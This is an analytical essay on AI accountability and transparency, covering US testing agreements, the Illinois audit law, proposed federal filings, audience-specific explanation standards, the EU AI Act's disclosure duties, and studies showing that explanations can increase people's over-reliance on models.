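Governments and advocates have tried or proposed several ways to put the idea of an expert forum into practice. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tests models for the government. *US government agency to safety test frontier AI models before release* (2026) reports that CAISI signed agreements in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed similar agreements almost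 two years earlier. According to index.vn's *Americans for Responsible Innovation urges US to vet AI models*, these agreements are voluntary, so a company can presumably stop cooperating if it objects to the questions.

Testing a model also reveals only part of what matters. The *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, recommends reviewing developers instead of individual models, on the grounds that a system's abilities now come from a combination of models, the software around them and computing power.

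The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which became law in July 2026, requires annual audits by independent private auditors. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, note that this requirement goes a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York. From 1 January 2028, it applies to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and use more than a set amount of computing power to train models.

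The auditor checks whether the company has written, published and followed a safety framework for catastrophic risks. The act defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A biased credit-scoring system would not qualify, however many people it harmed.

The auditor can see unredacted documents, although the company may insist that she read them on its premises and take no notes. Within 30 days of receiving her report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The company makes the redactions itself, on grounds such as trade secrets and national security, and must describe and justify them as far as those grounds permit. Even if the attorney general asks for the report, the act entitles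 the office only to a version with permitted redactions.

The third approach is a confidential filing. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026), published in October, reports on a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation to give the US government a closer look at the part AI plays in developing new models. Under the group's August blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), developers would file reports if they have trained or begun training a very large model and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would report every quarter, and within four business days of any material change. The plan is modelled on US securities law, which requires companies to file quarterly accounts and to report important events promptly.

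A filing would include, for example, how much computing power went to research that AI systems carried out on their own, and what share of their output a person had reviewed. The group gives a good reason for focusing on this subject. If AI speeds up AI research, new models could arrive too quickly for any regular cycle of standards and inspections, and the evidence would first appear inside the companies, which have reasons to keep it private.

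| | CAISI's testing agreements | Illinois audits from 2028 | Proposed federal filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the secrets? | CAISI's staff, as far as each company agrees | An auditor whom the company hires | A federal regulator |
| What do they see? | Models before release | Documents needed to check compliance, including unredacted ones | Measures of automated research and of how closely people supervise it |
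| Who can act? | Other parts of the government, since the agreements are voluntary | The attorney general, who can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | The regulator, which could investigate, tighten reporting duties and penalise false statements |
| What must the public get? | The agreements are not a law that entitles the public to results | A summary and a redacted report | An annual overview, plus summaries on safety and oversight |

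The Illinois penalty of $1 million is only 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that barely meets the revenue threshold, and it is trivial for the largest developers. A bad report that customers and investors read might cost a company more.

The American government, by contrast, can do far more than CAISI's agreements suggest. Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote in August that the administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria. Rocco complains in *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* that the White House chose to share its framework only with a small set of AI companies. Imposing severe consequences without known standards is a strange kind of accountability, because the company cannot know what it has to justify and nobody else can tell whether the decision was reasonable.

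### Who pays the auditor, and who checks her work?

Under the Illinois act, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, the developer may not make payment depend on the result, and the auditor must disclose any conflicts of interest. But the auditor will probably want next year's contract, and the developer can choose a more lenient auditor without saying why. The act penalises developers that break the rules but not auditors who do careless work.

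To address this problem, the August blueprint proposes that developers pay their fees into a fund administered by the regulator, which would then pay the auditors. It would also cap the share of its revenue that an audit firm could earn from one developer, and require firms to rotate. If there were enough competent firms, each developer would eventually choose one auditor for each kind of risk and the government would assign another. A marked difference between the two reports would trigger a review, so a firm that went easy on its client would risk being exposed by the auditor the government had assigned.

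Americans for Responsible Innovation says that no healthy market for such auditors exists today, so under its blueprint the government would at first carry out every examination itself. The government would permanently keep a share of them, partly to retain the skill to check private auditors' work. The blueprint compares this to the American board that inspects the auditors of listed companies. It would also let auditors be sued for negligence once public safety depended mainly on their findings.

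The blueprint also provides for oversight of the regulator. Courts would review emergency orders to stop a company's work, and the orders would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a judge to extend them. The scheme would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it, and a congressional watchdog would first review how well each part had worked. So elected politicians would be the final check on the regulator, which seems right, because another expert body above it would itself need oversight.

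The blueprint distinguishes compliance, whether a company follows its framework, from adequacy, whether the framework is good enough. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes the Illinois audits as confirming that companies comply with their own standards. A developer that promises little could therefore easily pass an audit that a more ambitious one might fail. Under the blueprint, the government would permanently retain the job of judging adequacy, and only compliance checks could pass to private firms.

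In a September 2026 letter to the US Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, similarly asked for mandatory independent audits and for binding standards written by the government rather than the companies.

### Capture

Regulators sometimes come to serve the industry they supervise, which economists call capture. An expert authority is especially vulnerable to capture because it needs people who understand the technology, and most of those people work for the companies or could earn more there. The August blueprint says that developers have the deepest technical expertise. It would let developers contribute to the standards but not write them, and would restrict people from moving between the regulator, the auditors and the companies they examine. These measures would help, although tight restrictions on movement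 could also leave the regulator short of people who know how a frontier model works.

Developers also try to shape the authority that will supervise them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a framework in which OpenAI proposed strengthening CAISI as the government's main institution for evaluating frontier models. It would also write state requirements, including the Illinois ones, into federal law and then stop states from adding their own. A company would prefer one federal supervisor to fifty state ones, particularly if it had helped design the federal one, though OpenAI may also sincerely want competent testing, and a single set of rules has obvious advantages for everyone.

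Regulatory capture is harder when there are several supervisors, because a developer that wins over one still has to satisfy the others. This is a good argument for the blueprint's rule that federal requirements should set a minimum and leave states free to demand more. Companies would have to duplicate some work, which seems tolerable for a handful of very rich ones.

Politicians, like industry, can capture a testing body. A body inside a government department depends on the politicians who run the department, and they may want to help a favoured company or punish one that criticises them. Published criteria would protect against this better than rules about where the staff used to work.

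### Auditors inside the company and outside it

A company can also employ its own auditors. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues proposed a procedure for internal audits in 2020 and argued for outside oversight in 2022. Internal and external audits have nearly opposite strengths.

An internal auditor can read a credit model's code and examine the model while the firm is still building it, when it is easy to change. Kroll and colleagues point out that anyone who can see inside a program can run every test that an outsider could, and can also work out which tests are likely to expose a fault. Outsiders who see only the inputs and outputs may learn little about why the program behaves as it does. In one experiment they cite, researchers found that changing a user's stated gender changed which job advertisements appeared, including those for highly paid jobs. The researchers could not identify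 the cause or tell whether the result would hold beyond the cases they had tried.

The internal auditor reports to the people whose work she is judging. If she finds that the deduction for certain districts falls mainly on one ethnic group, her managers can keep the deduction anyway. On Bovens's definition the managers may be a forum for the engineers, but nobody has yet called the firm itself to account. An outside auditor doesn't work for the firm, so she can ask questions it would rather avoid. De Laat adds that probing a system from outside takes a great deal of labour and yields limited information, so even an independent auditor may learn little.

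The obvious solution is to give outsiders the same access as insiders, as Illinois does for the auditor the company hires. This removes much of the technical disadvantage, but the law and the company's framework still determine which questions the audit addresses. The act gives no access to a university researcher who suspects some other danger. Giving everyone access would raise de Laat's concerns about leaks again, but a regulator could give selected researchers access on the same confidential terms as auditors. Internal audits would still be useful for catching mistakes early, provided the outside auditor could see their results, including those that managers ignored.

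### What the people represented find out

Suppose the regulator inspects the bank, finds that the deduction is unlawful and privately orders the bank to remove it. Future applicants benefit, but the woman whose loan the bank refused may never hear of it, so she may not know that she has grounds to ask again. She would be in the same position if the regulator had found nothing or had never looked. When a regulator works in complete secrecy, the people it acts for can't tell whether it is doing its job.

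A defender of confidential oversight can answer that an authority could keep the evidence secret and still publish its conclusions. It could say what it examined, how, and what it ordered, and leave out the formula. The Illinois act partly follows this approach, since the audit report must explain the auditor's methods as well as her findings, and some of that should remain after redaction. From 2029 the state must also report to the governor and legislature each year on serious incidents, but only in anonymous and aggregated form. A reader could learn that incidents had become more common, but not which company to avoid.

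Knowing an audit's result does not give injured people a remedy either. They cannot sue under the Illinois act, and any penalties go into a fund connected with the attorney general's office. The act leaves their rights under other laws intact, so the most valuable part of an audit for them might be a published finding that they could use in court.

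## The view that each audience is owed a different account

On this view, the bank owes the regulator and the loan applicant different accounts. Calling a system "transparent" is therefore incomplete without specifying for whom it is transparent and what that person has to decide.

### From job titles to purposes

The idea grew out of research on explainable AI (XAI), which develops ways to show people why a model produced a given result. Much of this research did not specify whom the explanations were for, and *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) observes that they often made most sense to the people who build models. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) had already argued that researchers should ask to whom a system is interpretable, rather than whether it is. It distinguished six roles and used a loan as one example.

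| Role | In the loan case | What this person wants to know |
|---|---|---|
| Creator | Whoever built the scoring system | How to improve it |
| Operator | The employee who deals with customers | Whether the data are right and what to pass on |
| Executor | The senior staff who decide how to use the score | Whether the bank is making good decisions |
| Decision-subject | The applicant | Why the bank refused her, and how to challenge or change that |
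| Data-subject | Earlier borrowers whose records trained the model | How their data affect decisions about other people |
| Examiner | A regulator or ombudsman | Whether the system is safe and follows the rules |

The list includes people whom the other views mostly overlook. Someone who repaid a loan ten years ago may not know that a model was trained on her record. She never sees the model's scores, so explaining any one of them wouldn't help her. She needs to know how the system uses data. The list also separates the clerk from the managers. When an applicant demands reasons at the counter, the clerk is only passing on a decision, under rules that other people chose.

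Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, reviewed what five groups hope to get from explanations. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) lists these groups as users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. The 2021 review also distinguished wanting a system to have a property, such as fairness, from wanting to be able to tell whether it has that property. An explanation can help an applicant tell whether a scoring model is fair without making the model any fairer.

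Suresh and colleagues propose describing people by what they know and what they are trying to do. Knowledge can be formal (learned from theory), instrumental (learned by using tools) or personal, and it can concern machine learning, the subject of the data or the wider social setting. They think sorting people by role is too crude, because a doctor and a patient may both count as "consumers" of a diagnostic model although they need very different explanations. They find a scale from novice to expert no better, because it ignores what people know from experience.

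The applicant may know nothing about machine learning, but she knows why she missed a payment, and she may know that lenders used to avoid her district. If the bank told her about the 30 points it deducts for her address, she might see what was wrong with the deduction faster than the engineer who added it. Suresh and colleagues add that people in different roles can share a goal. For example, an activist may want to test a model on cases she chooses, just as its developers do. The researchers applied their scheme to 58 papers and found that it could describe the people in them consistently. This suggests that the scheme is flexible, but not that explanations designed with it work better.

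People also move between roles. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) cites an interview study in which people adopted the viewpoints of different roles at different times, including roles they did not hold. A bank clerk whose own loan application is rejected will want to know what any applicant would, but will understand the explanation better than most applicants.

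### Policymakers and engineers use different words

Even people who agree on the audience may misunderstand each other. *Think About the Stakeholders First!* (Bell, Nov and Stoyanovich, 2022) collects the terms that policymakers and technologists use to discuss the transparency of AI systems.

| Group | Terms |
|---|---|
| Policymakers | Transparency, accountability, understandable, legibility, traceability, redress |
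| Technologists | Explainability, transparency, interpretability, intelligibility, understandability, comprehensibility, recourse |

"Accountability" appears only on the policymakers' list. Nearly all the technologists' words describe how well somebody understands a system, not whether anybody has to answer to that person. The policymakers' list ends with "redress" and the technologists' with "recourse". Bell and colleagues treat the two as nearly the same thing, but they describe recourse partly as knowing how to change an outcome. A legislator who asks for redress probably wants a bank to correct its mistakes, but an engineer who hears "recourse" might build a tool that advises applicants to earn more.

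Bell and colleagues recommend that designers identify the people who need to understand a system, their goals, and the question an explanation should answer, in that order, before choosing a technical method. They illustrate this with a system that Portugal's national employment agency uses to predict who will stay out of work for a year or more. It rates each unemployed person as low, medium or high risk, and job counsellors use the rating when they assign people to training or help with job searches.

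The counsellors received an explanation of each rating, showing which factors pushed it up or down. Policy officials at the agency received an audit of the whole system for bias. Nobody designed an explanation for the unemployed people. Someone wrongly rated as low risk might miss out on training and have good reason to appeal, but would have no explanation to base the appeal on.

The explanations may not have served the counsellors well either. Bell and colleagues report that the explanations made people more confident in their decisions but made those decisions somewhat worse. Evaluators therefore need to check whether an explanation improved its audience's decisions, as well as asking whether the audience found it helpful.

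### Reports for investors, and a case for users

Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies and civil society groups, applied the same idea in its 2026 draft recommendations on what companies should disclose about AI in their financial, sustainability and other public reports. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue for this approach in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*. Wallace works for the organisation and Allison-Hope is a consultant to it.

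They say a company should first know who will read its report and what those readers have to decide. Investors decide where to put money, governments decide what to regulate, and campaigners decide what to press for. A model's scores on technical tests may help a researcher or a customer but are unlikely to mean much to an investor, who may care more about who on the board is responsible for risk. The company should then report whatever is material to its main readers' decisions. It should also report regularly and in a standard form, so that readers can compare one year or one company with another.

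Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023) put users at the centre in *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*. They found at least seven definitions of transparency in use, from disclosing how a company collects data to publishing enough detail for others to reproduce a result. They judge all of this work by whether it helps give users information that is understandable, relevant to what they have seen the system do, and honest. A technically impressive picture of a model's inner workings may fail all three tests. They worry that such pictures, although useful to experts, could persuade critics to trust a system that doesn't deserve it.

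*Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) noted that users were barely represented in the research, which is a good reason to emphasise them. But "user" is ambiguous. The early draft of the EU's AI Act used it for the organisation that puts a system to work, so the user of the credit score would have been the bank. In ordinary speech it might be the clerk. In Mei and colleagues' example of a rejected loan application, the user is the person who receives the explanation, although she has never used the system. If "users first" means putting the bank or its clerk first, it could repeat what happened in Portugal. Bell and colleagues suggest that designers might give more weight to affected people than to managers or auditors, which is closer to what Mei and colleagues seem to want.

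### A standard with five audiences

The most detailed attempt to put the view into practice is IEEE 7001-2021, a technical standard from an international association of engineers. It covers systems ranging from care robots to software that recommends loans. According to the AI Standards Hub's *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2022), it was published in March 2022 and is free to read. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) explains how the standard works, based on the draft.

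The standard defines transparency as a transfer of information to a stakeholder, a person with an interest in the system. The information has to be honest, relevant to the causes of what the system did, and in a form that is meaningful to that person. The five groups of stakeholders are users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5. Every level describes a feature, and an assessor checks whether it is present. Winfield and colleagues give shortened versions of two of the scales as they apply to robots.

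| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual that sets out how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive version of the manual, such as a simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, commands and movements |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | The same log in a standard format, with the robot's main decisions |
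| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if …?" | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Not defined for robots in the draft; for systems in general, a continuous explanation that adapts to the user | Tools that help investigators to visualise the log |

The investigators' levels build on one another, so a robot cannot reach level 4 without the features of levels 1 to 3. The users' levels can be met separately, so a designer could offer the simulation without the manual.

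Suppose a care home buys a robot that reminds residents to take their medicine. The robot comes with a printed manual, records its surroundings, and keeps a log in a standard format that includes each main decision and the reason for it. It scores level 1 for users and level 4 for accident investigators. If it fails to remind a resident one evening, an investigator can work out why, but the resident can't ask it. A second robot answers "why" and "what if" questions aloud but records nothing, so it scores level 4 for users and level 0 for investigators. The standard gives each group a separate score because the averages, 2.5 for the first robot and 2 for the second, wouldn't help the resident or the investigator.

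Winfield and colleagues also show how a company could set targets before it builds anything. In their example, the maker of a hospital cleaning robot aims for level 4 for lawyers, level 3 for accident investigators and levels 1 and 2 for users. The maker also records why it doesn't aim higher. For instance, it explains that users don't need to question the robot because it does only a few things and signals them with lights and sounds. Recording these reasons is sensible because an outsider can dispute a written reason more easily than an omission.

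The scales look less precise to people who have to apply them. Schor, Norval and colleagues (2024), in *Mind The Gap*, interviewed 22 people who design or build such systems. Each considered one of the first three user levels in one of two situations from the standard's appendices, credit scoring or video moderation. Four found the level appropriate, eleven found it appropriate under certain conditions, and seven did not find it appropriate. The levels are supposed to be testable, but one engineer said he could not tell whether he had provided "accessible information", as level 1 requires, because he didn't know who the users were or what they needed to know. Most of the interviewees worked in France and many in small firms, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

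Another weakness of the credit example is that it treats loan applicants as users and recommends only levels 1 to 3 for them. An applicant would get an explanation of the refusal but could not ask what would have happened with a higher income or without the missed payment. Those are level 4 questions, and probably the ones she most wants to ask.

Winikoff and colleagues devised a scoresheet for explanations that also rates their reliability, since an invented explanation can be worse than none. The international standard ISO/IEC 12792, published in 2025, sets out a common vocabulary for the information an organisation might disclose. iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025) describes it as a taxonomy that relates each element to different stakeholders' goals.

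### Who must inform whom under the AI Act

Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The AI Act, by contrast, requires particular organisations to inform particular audiences, so it roughly illustrates the view. The 2026 amendments changed some of its dates. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on an unofficial website about the Act, calculates that they postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and by 12 months for AI in regulated products. The table shows the main information duties as of December 2026.

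| Who informs? | Whom? | About what? | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a general-purpose model | Firms that build systems on the model | What the model can and cannot do | Yes, since August 2025 |
| Developer of a general-purpose model | The AI Office, on request | Technical documentation | Yes, since August 2025 |
| Developer of a general-purpose model | The public | A summary of the training data | Yes, since August 2025 |
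| Developer of a chatbot or similar system | People who interact with it | That they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious | Yes, since 2 August 2026 |
| Developer of a system that generates text, images, sound or video | Anyone whose software can read the mark | That the content is artificial | Yes, since 2 August 2026 for new systems and 2 December 2026 for older ones |
| Deployer that publishes a deepfake | People who see or hear it | That the content is artificial | Yes, since 2 August 2026 |
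| Developer of a high-risk system | Deployers | How the system works, how accurate it is and how to oversee it | Not before 2 December 2027 |
| Deployer of a system listed in Annex III | People about whom it makes or helps to make decisions | That the deployer is using the system on them | Not before 2 December 2027 |

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and the amendments gave it a larger role in enforcement, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models on the market before August 2025 into compliance. Those that release a model under a free and open licence still have to publish the summary, but they generally don't have to prepare the documentation for the AI Office or for other firms unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

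The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) sets out the two dates for marking artificial content. The mark has to be machine-readable, so a person looking at a fake photograph may not see the mark unless her browser or social media platform reads it and shows her a notice. The Act therefore relies on an intermediary that the developer doesn't control.

If the loan applicant writes to a chatbot on the bank's website in December 2026, the AI Act entitles her to know that it is a machine. Because the high-risk rules have been delayed, the Act does not yet entitle her to know that a machine scored her application, although the GDPR may. Her right to an explanation under Article 86 is probably also on hold. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the amendments because she thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. She says the changes were mostly cosmetic and only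 gave Brussels more time.

Even when all of these duties apply, they will leave some people out. The AI Act will not require the scoring firm or the bank to tell earlier borrowers that a model was trained on their records. These borrowers belong to one of the six groups that Tomsett and colleagues list, and they will have to rely on data protection law instead.

### An interest is not an entitlement

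A person can want an explanation without being owed one. One of Tomsett and colleagues' scenarios illustrates this, though they did not intend it to. In a military operation, an AI system helps to identify a person whom soldiers have orders to kill or capture. He is a decision-subject, like the loan applicant, and he would very much like to know how the system recognises people so that he can avoid being identified. Hardly anyone thinks that the army owes him this information during the operation. Since he and the loan applicant have the same role, something else must explain why she has a claim to an explanation and he does not.

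Asking which decision the information is for doesn't solve the problem either, because a competitor deciding whether to copy the scoring model also has a clear purpose. Materiality has the same gap, because a fact is material only in relation to a report's main readers, and somebody has to choose them. Allison-Hope and Wallace say that much of their work focuses on investors. A report could include every fact material to investors and still leave out much that matters to a translator whose fees have fallen because of a language model.

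Defenders can reply that they never meant to say who is entitled to an account, because the other views already do that. Once an audience has a claim under one of those views, the audience's knowledge and purpose determine what would satisfy it. This is the best way to read the view, but it means the view cannot replace the others.

### Conflicting accounts and convenient audiences

The bank could tell the applicant only that she needed a higher income, but tell the regulator about the missed payment. Both accounts would be true, but if the record of the missed payment is an old error, she would never see the account that could help her. In November 2026, Anthropic's investors and the readers of its safety report likewise got different impressions from accurate statements.

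Serving one audience can also harm another. The device that lets investigators replay an accident in the care home also records the residents. Winfield and colleagues accept that transparency can conflict with privacy and security, and say that designers need to weigh the risks in each case.

Drawing every account from the same record solves part of the problem. Winikoff and colleagues point out that an explanation taken from a log of what the system did is more trustworthy than one from a second model built to imitate the system. Accounts can then differ in length and vocabulary, but none should leave its reader with a belief that a fuller account would correct. The bank's letter about income fails this test if it leads the applicant to think that her file is in order. A regulator that saw both accounts could catch the problem if it were assigned to compare them.

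A company may also pick the audience that is easiest to satisfy. A product complies with IEEE 7001 if it reaches level 1 for only one of the five groups, so a robot maker could comply by supplying only a manual. Winfield and colleagues reply that claiming compliance alone would be misleading, and that a proper description would give the result for each group. They add that the minimum may be adequate for a harmless product, and that an ethical risk assessment should guide the choice of levels. This is reasonable, but the company may well carry out that assessment itself, and a customer who sees the standard's name on the box may not know to ask for the results for the other four groups.

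A law can take the choice away from the company by naming the audiences, as the AI Act does. But lawmakers can also overlook people, and so can public bodies. The Portuguese employment agency left unemployed people without an explanation, though it had no obvious commercial reason to do so. Bell and colleagues recommend involving the people concerned in the design of a system. Had the agency done this, an unemployed person would probably have asked how to appeal.

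## The view that transparency is the wrong thing to ask for

If the scoring firm published everything, including its formula, training data and test results, the loan applicant could read that she lost 30 points because of her address, but the firm could keep deducting them. Sceptics about transparency think such cases are typical, and some think that demanding more information can make organisations behave worse.

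### Seeing, understanding and governing

Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, criticise the assumption that people who can see inside a system will understand it, and that people who understand it can govern it. They list ten limits of transparency, some of which overlap. The most serious concerns power. Exposure changes an organisation's conduct only if the organisation fears embarrassment or somebody else can act on the information. Data brokers, which collect and sell personal records, have withstood years of calls for openness, partly because a record often can't be traced to its source once it enters the trade. If bad practices continue after everyone knows about them, the public may become more cynical.

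Even people with complete access to a system may not understand what they see. In 2015 Google's photo app labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. Ananny and Crawford report that the engineers could not say precisely where the fault lay, despite having full access to the system's design. An outsider with the code would presumably have done no better. This problem is much greater for neural networks than for the scoring firm's formula, which anyone can check by hand.

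Systems also change, so an algorithm's code and all its data would show only how it worked at one moment. The cause of a bad decision may also lie outside the algorithm, for example in the bank's threshold or in an old error in data that a broker sold to the firm. Ananny and Crawford therefore recommend looking across a system, at the people, organisations and machines that make it up, instead of only inside it.

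Ananny and Crawford turn each limit of transparency into a question about accountability. If exposure cannot shame a company, who has power over it? If even the people who built a system cannot explain its failures, is it ready for use, and should anyone build it at all? The last question is valuable because people who demand transparency often assume that the system will exist. But Ananny and Crawford do not say who should ask these questions or what should happen if a company ignores them. Like transparency, their alternative needs a forum with some power.

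### When reporting takes the place of good conduct

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), a set of excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, that deception, not secrecy, undermines trust. Close relatives trust one another without disclosing all their finances, and patients trust doctors partly because doctors keep secrets. Publishing more information does not stop anyone from lying. It may even encourage evasion, because people who know that everything they write will become public may "massage the truth". For instance, an employer who expects an employee to read the reference may write something bland and useless.

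O'Neill also thinks that organisations start working to look good in the report. If a school's funding depends on its exam results, it has a reason to choose the exam board with the easiest papers. A hospital that has to shorten its waiting list has a reason to favour the procedures that shorten it fastest, even if other patients need treatment more urgently. Doctors also spend time on records that they could have spent listening to patients. Similarly, an AI developer that wanted a high transparency score could document its easy safety tests thoroughly and never run the hard ones.

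O'Neill proposes "intelligent accountability", in which organisations keep some freedom to run themselves and give an account to independent people with enough time and experience to judge it. The public would need less information, but they would need to be able to trace it to a source and check it. *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017), a later briefing, says that judging whether an institution is trustworthy means judging its honesty, competence and reliability. It argues that transparency only puts material in the public domain, where many people cannot find, understand or assess it. It grants that transparency gives institutions some incentive to meet the standards expected of them.

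Her evidence that transparency damages trust is weak. She observes that trust seems to have fallen as transparency has increased, but in the same lectures she doubts that trust has fallen at all, since people who tell pollsters they distrust institutions still drink the tap water and ask for operations. The schools and hospitals in her examples were responding to targets, often with money attached, so the examples are better evidence against bad targets than against publication. Her point about checking is stronger. If the scoring firm announces that its model is fair, the applicant needs some way to find out who tested it and to question them, which more documents from the firm would not give her.

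### Opaque and clear, soft and hard

Fox (2007), in *The uncertain relationship between transparency and accountability*, asks which kinds of transparency produce which kinds of accountability, and he distinguishes two kinds of each. He notes that transparency works through shame, so it may not affect people who feel none.

| | What it means | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque transparency | The organisation releases information that is unreliable or does not reveal how it behaves in practice | The scoring firm publishes a brochure about its commitment to fairness |
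| Clear transparency | The organisation releases reliable information about its performance and about who is responsible | The firm publishes error rates for each group and names the manager who approved the deduction |
| Soft accountability | The organisation has to answer for its conduct | The manager has to justify the deduction to a regulator |
| Hard accountability | Somebody can impose sanctions or require compensation | The regulator fines the firm or makes it compensate applicants |

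Clear transparency overlaps with soft accountability, which is answerability alone. An organisation that has to produce reliable information about what it did, and who was responsible, has already begun to answer for its conduct. The brochure does not provide that information, and publishing more brochures would not either. Hard accountability lies outside the overlap because it requires the power to impose a penalty, which even an honest and detailed answer does not give anyone.

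### An experiment with apartment prices

Many people hope that seeing how a model works will help them notice when it goes wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that tested this with 3,800 people in the United States. Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a linear regression, a formula that multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed number and adds up the results.

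The first experiment randomly divided 1,250 participants into five groups. Four groups had a model that used either two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Half of the people with each model could see its formula, and the other half saw only its predictions. The fifth group had no model. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the two models gave the same prediction for all but one of them. After ten practice apartments, participants went through twelve more. For each, those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw the actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

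The last two apartments were traps. Both models added $350,000 for every bathroom and made no adjustment for how unusual it is for an apartment to have more bathrooms than bedrooms. One, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the two extra bathrooms alone added $700,000 to the prediction.

People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it better. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions followed those, although everyone would have done better on average by accepting the predictions. On the apartment with three bathrooms, seeing a formula made people worse at correcting the model's mistake, and their estimates stayed closer to the inflated prediction than those of people who couldn't see one.

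The result held up in a second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to ordinary American levels. In the third, about 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who saw the formula were no worse at correcting its errors than those who didn't. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The formula again made people worse at correcting the model when they saw no warning, but the warning essentially eliminated the difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that people were so busy with the numbers in the formula that they overlooked the strange apartment.

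### Newer studies with language models

These experiments are old, and few people worry about a formula with two numbers in it. But Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found something similar with a language model. They asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right for exactly three-quarters of the cars. Everyone saw the model's overall verdict. Some people also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details, and some saw written explanations.

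People who saw the separate verdicts accepted correct advice more often (74.7% of the time, against 69.8%) but overruled wrong advice less often (35.8%, against 41.9%). The change came from cars on which the two verdicts agreed. People took agreement as confirmation, although the study deliberately used cars for which agreement did not make the advice any more likely to be right. When the verdicts visibly conflicted, people ignored the conflict. This breakdown was exploratory, and only eight of the cars combined agreement with wrong advice, so the exact figures should be treated with caution.

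Written explanations increased the share of correct decisions, but they didn't make people detectably better at catching errors. The group that saw both the explanations and the separate verdicts got 66.9% of the cars right, compared with 61.8% for the group that saw neither. Anyone who had accepted every piece of advice would have got 75% right. The extra information helped mainly because people deferred more to an adviser that was better at the task than they were. As models improve, deferring to them will lead to the right answer more often, which will make the remaining errors harder for people to catch.

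*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result. The researchers gave 308 people difficult factual questions with chatbot answers prepared in advance, and half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The explanations gave supporting detail for the answer and may not reflect how the model arrived at it. The table shows how often people agreed with the chatbot.

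| What came with the answer | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with so many wrong answers partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong, whereas sources made them more likely to accept correct answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. This fits O'Neill's view that people need something they can check. But most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source, so they did not do the checking themselves.

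People also agreed with fewer wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves (69.7%) than when they were consistent (83.3%). One self-contradictory answer stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.

The most worrying result for accountability is that people were less likely to say they would ask a follow-up question when a wrong answer came with an explanation. They said they would ask one 65.3% of the time when the answer had neither an explanation nor sources, but only 27.6% of the time when it had an explanation. A fluent explanation may therefore discourage the questioning that accountability depends on. The bank's letter could have the same effect on the applicant.

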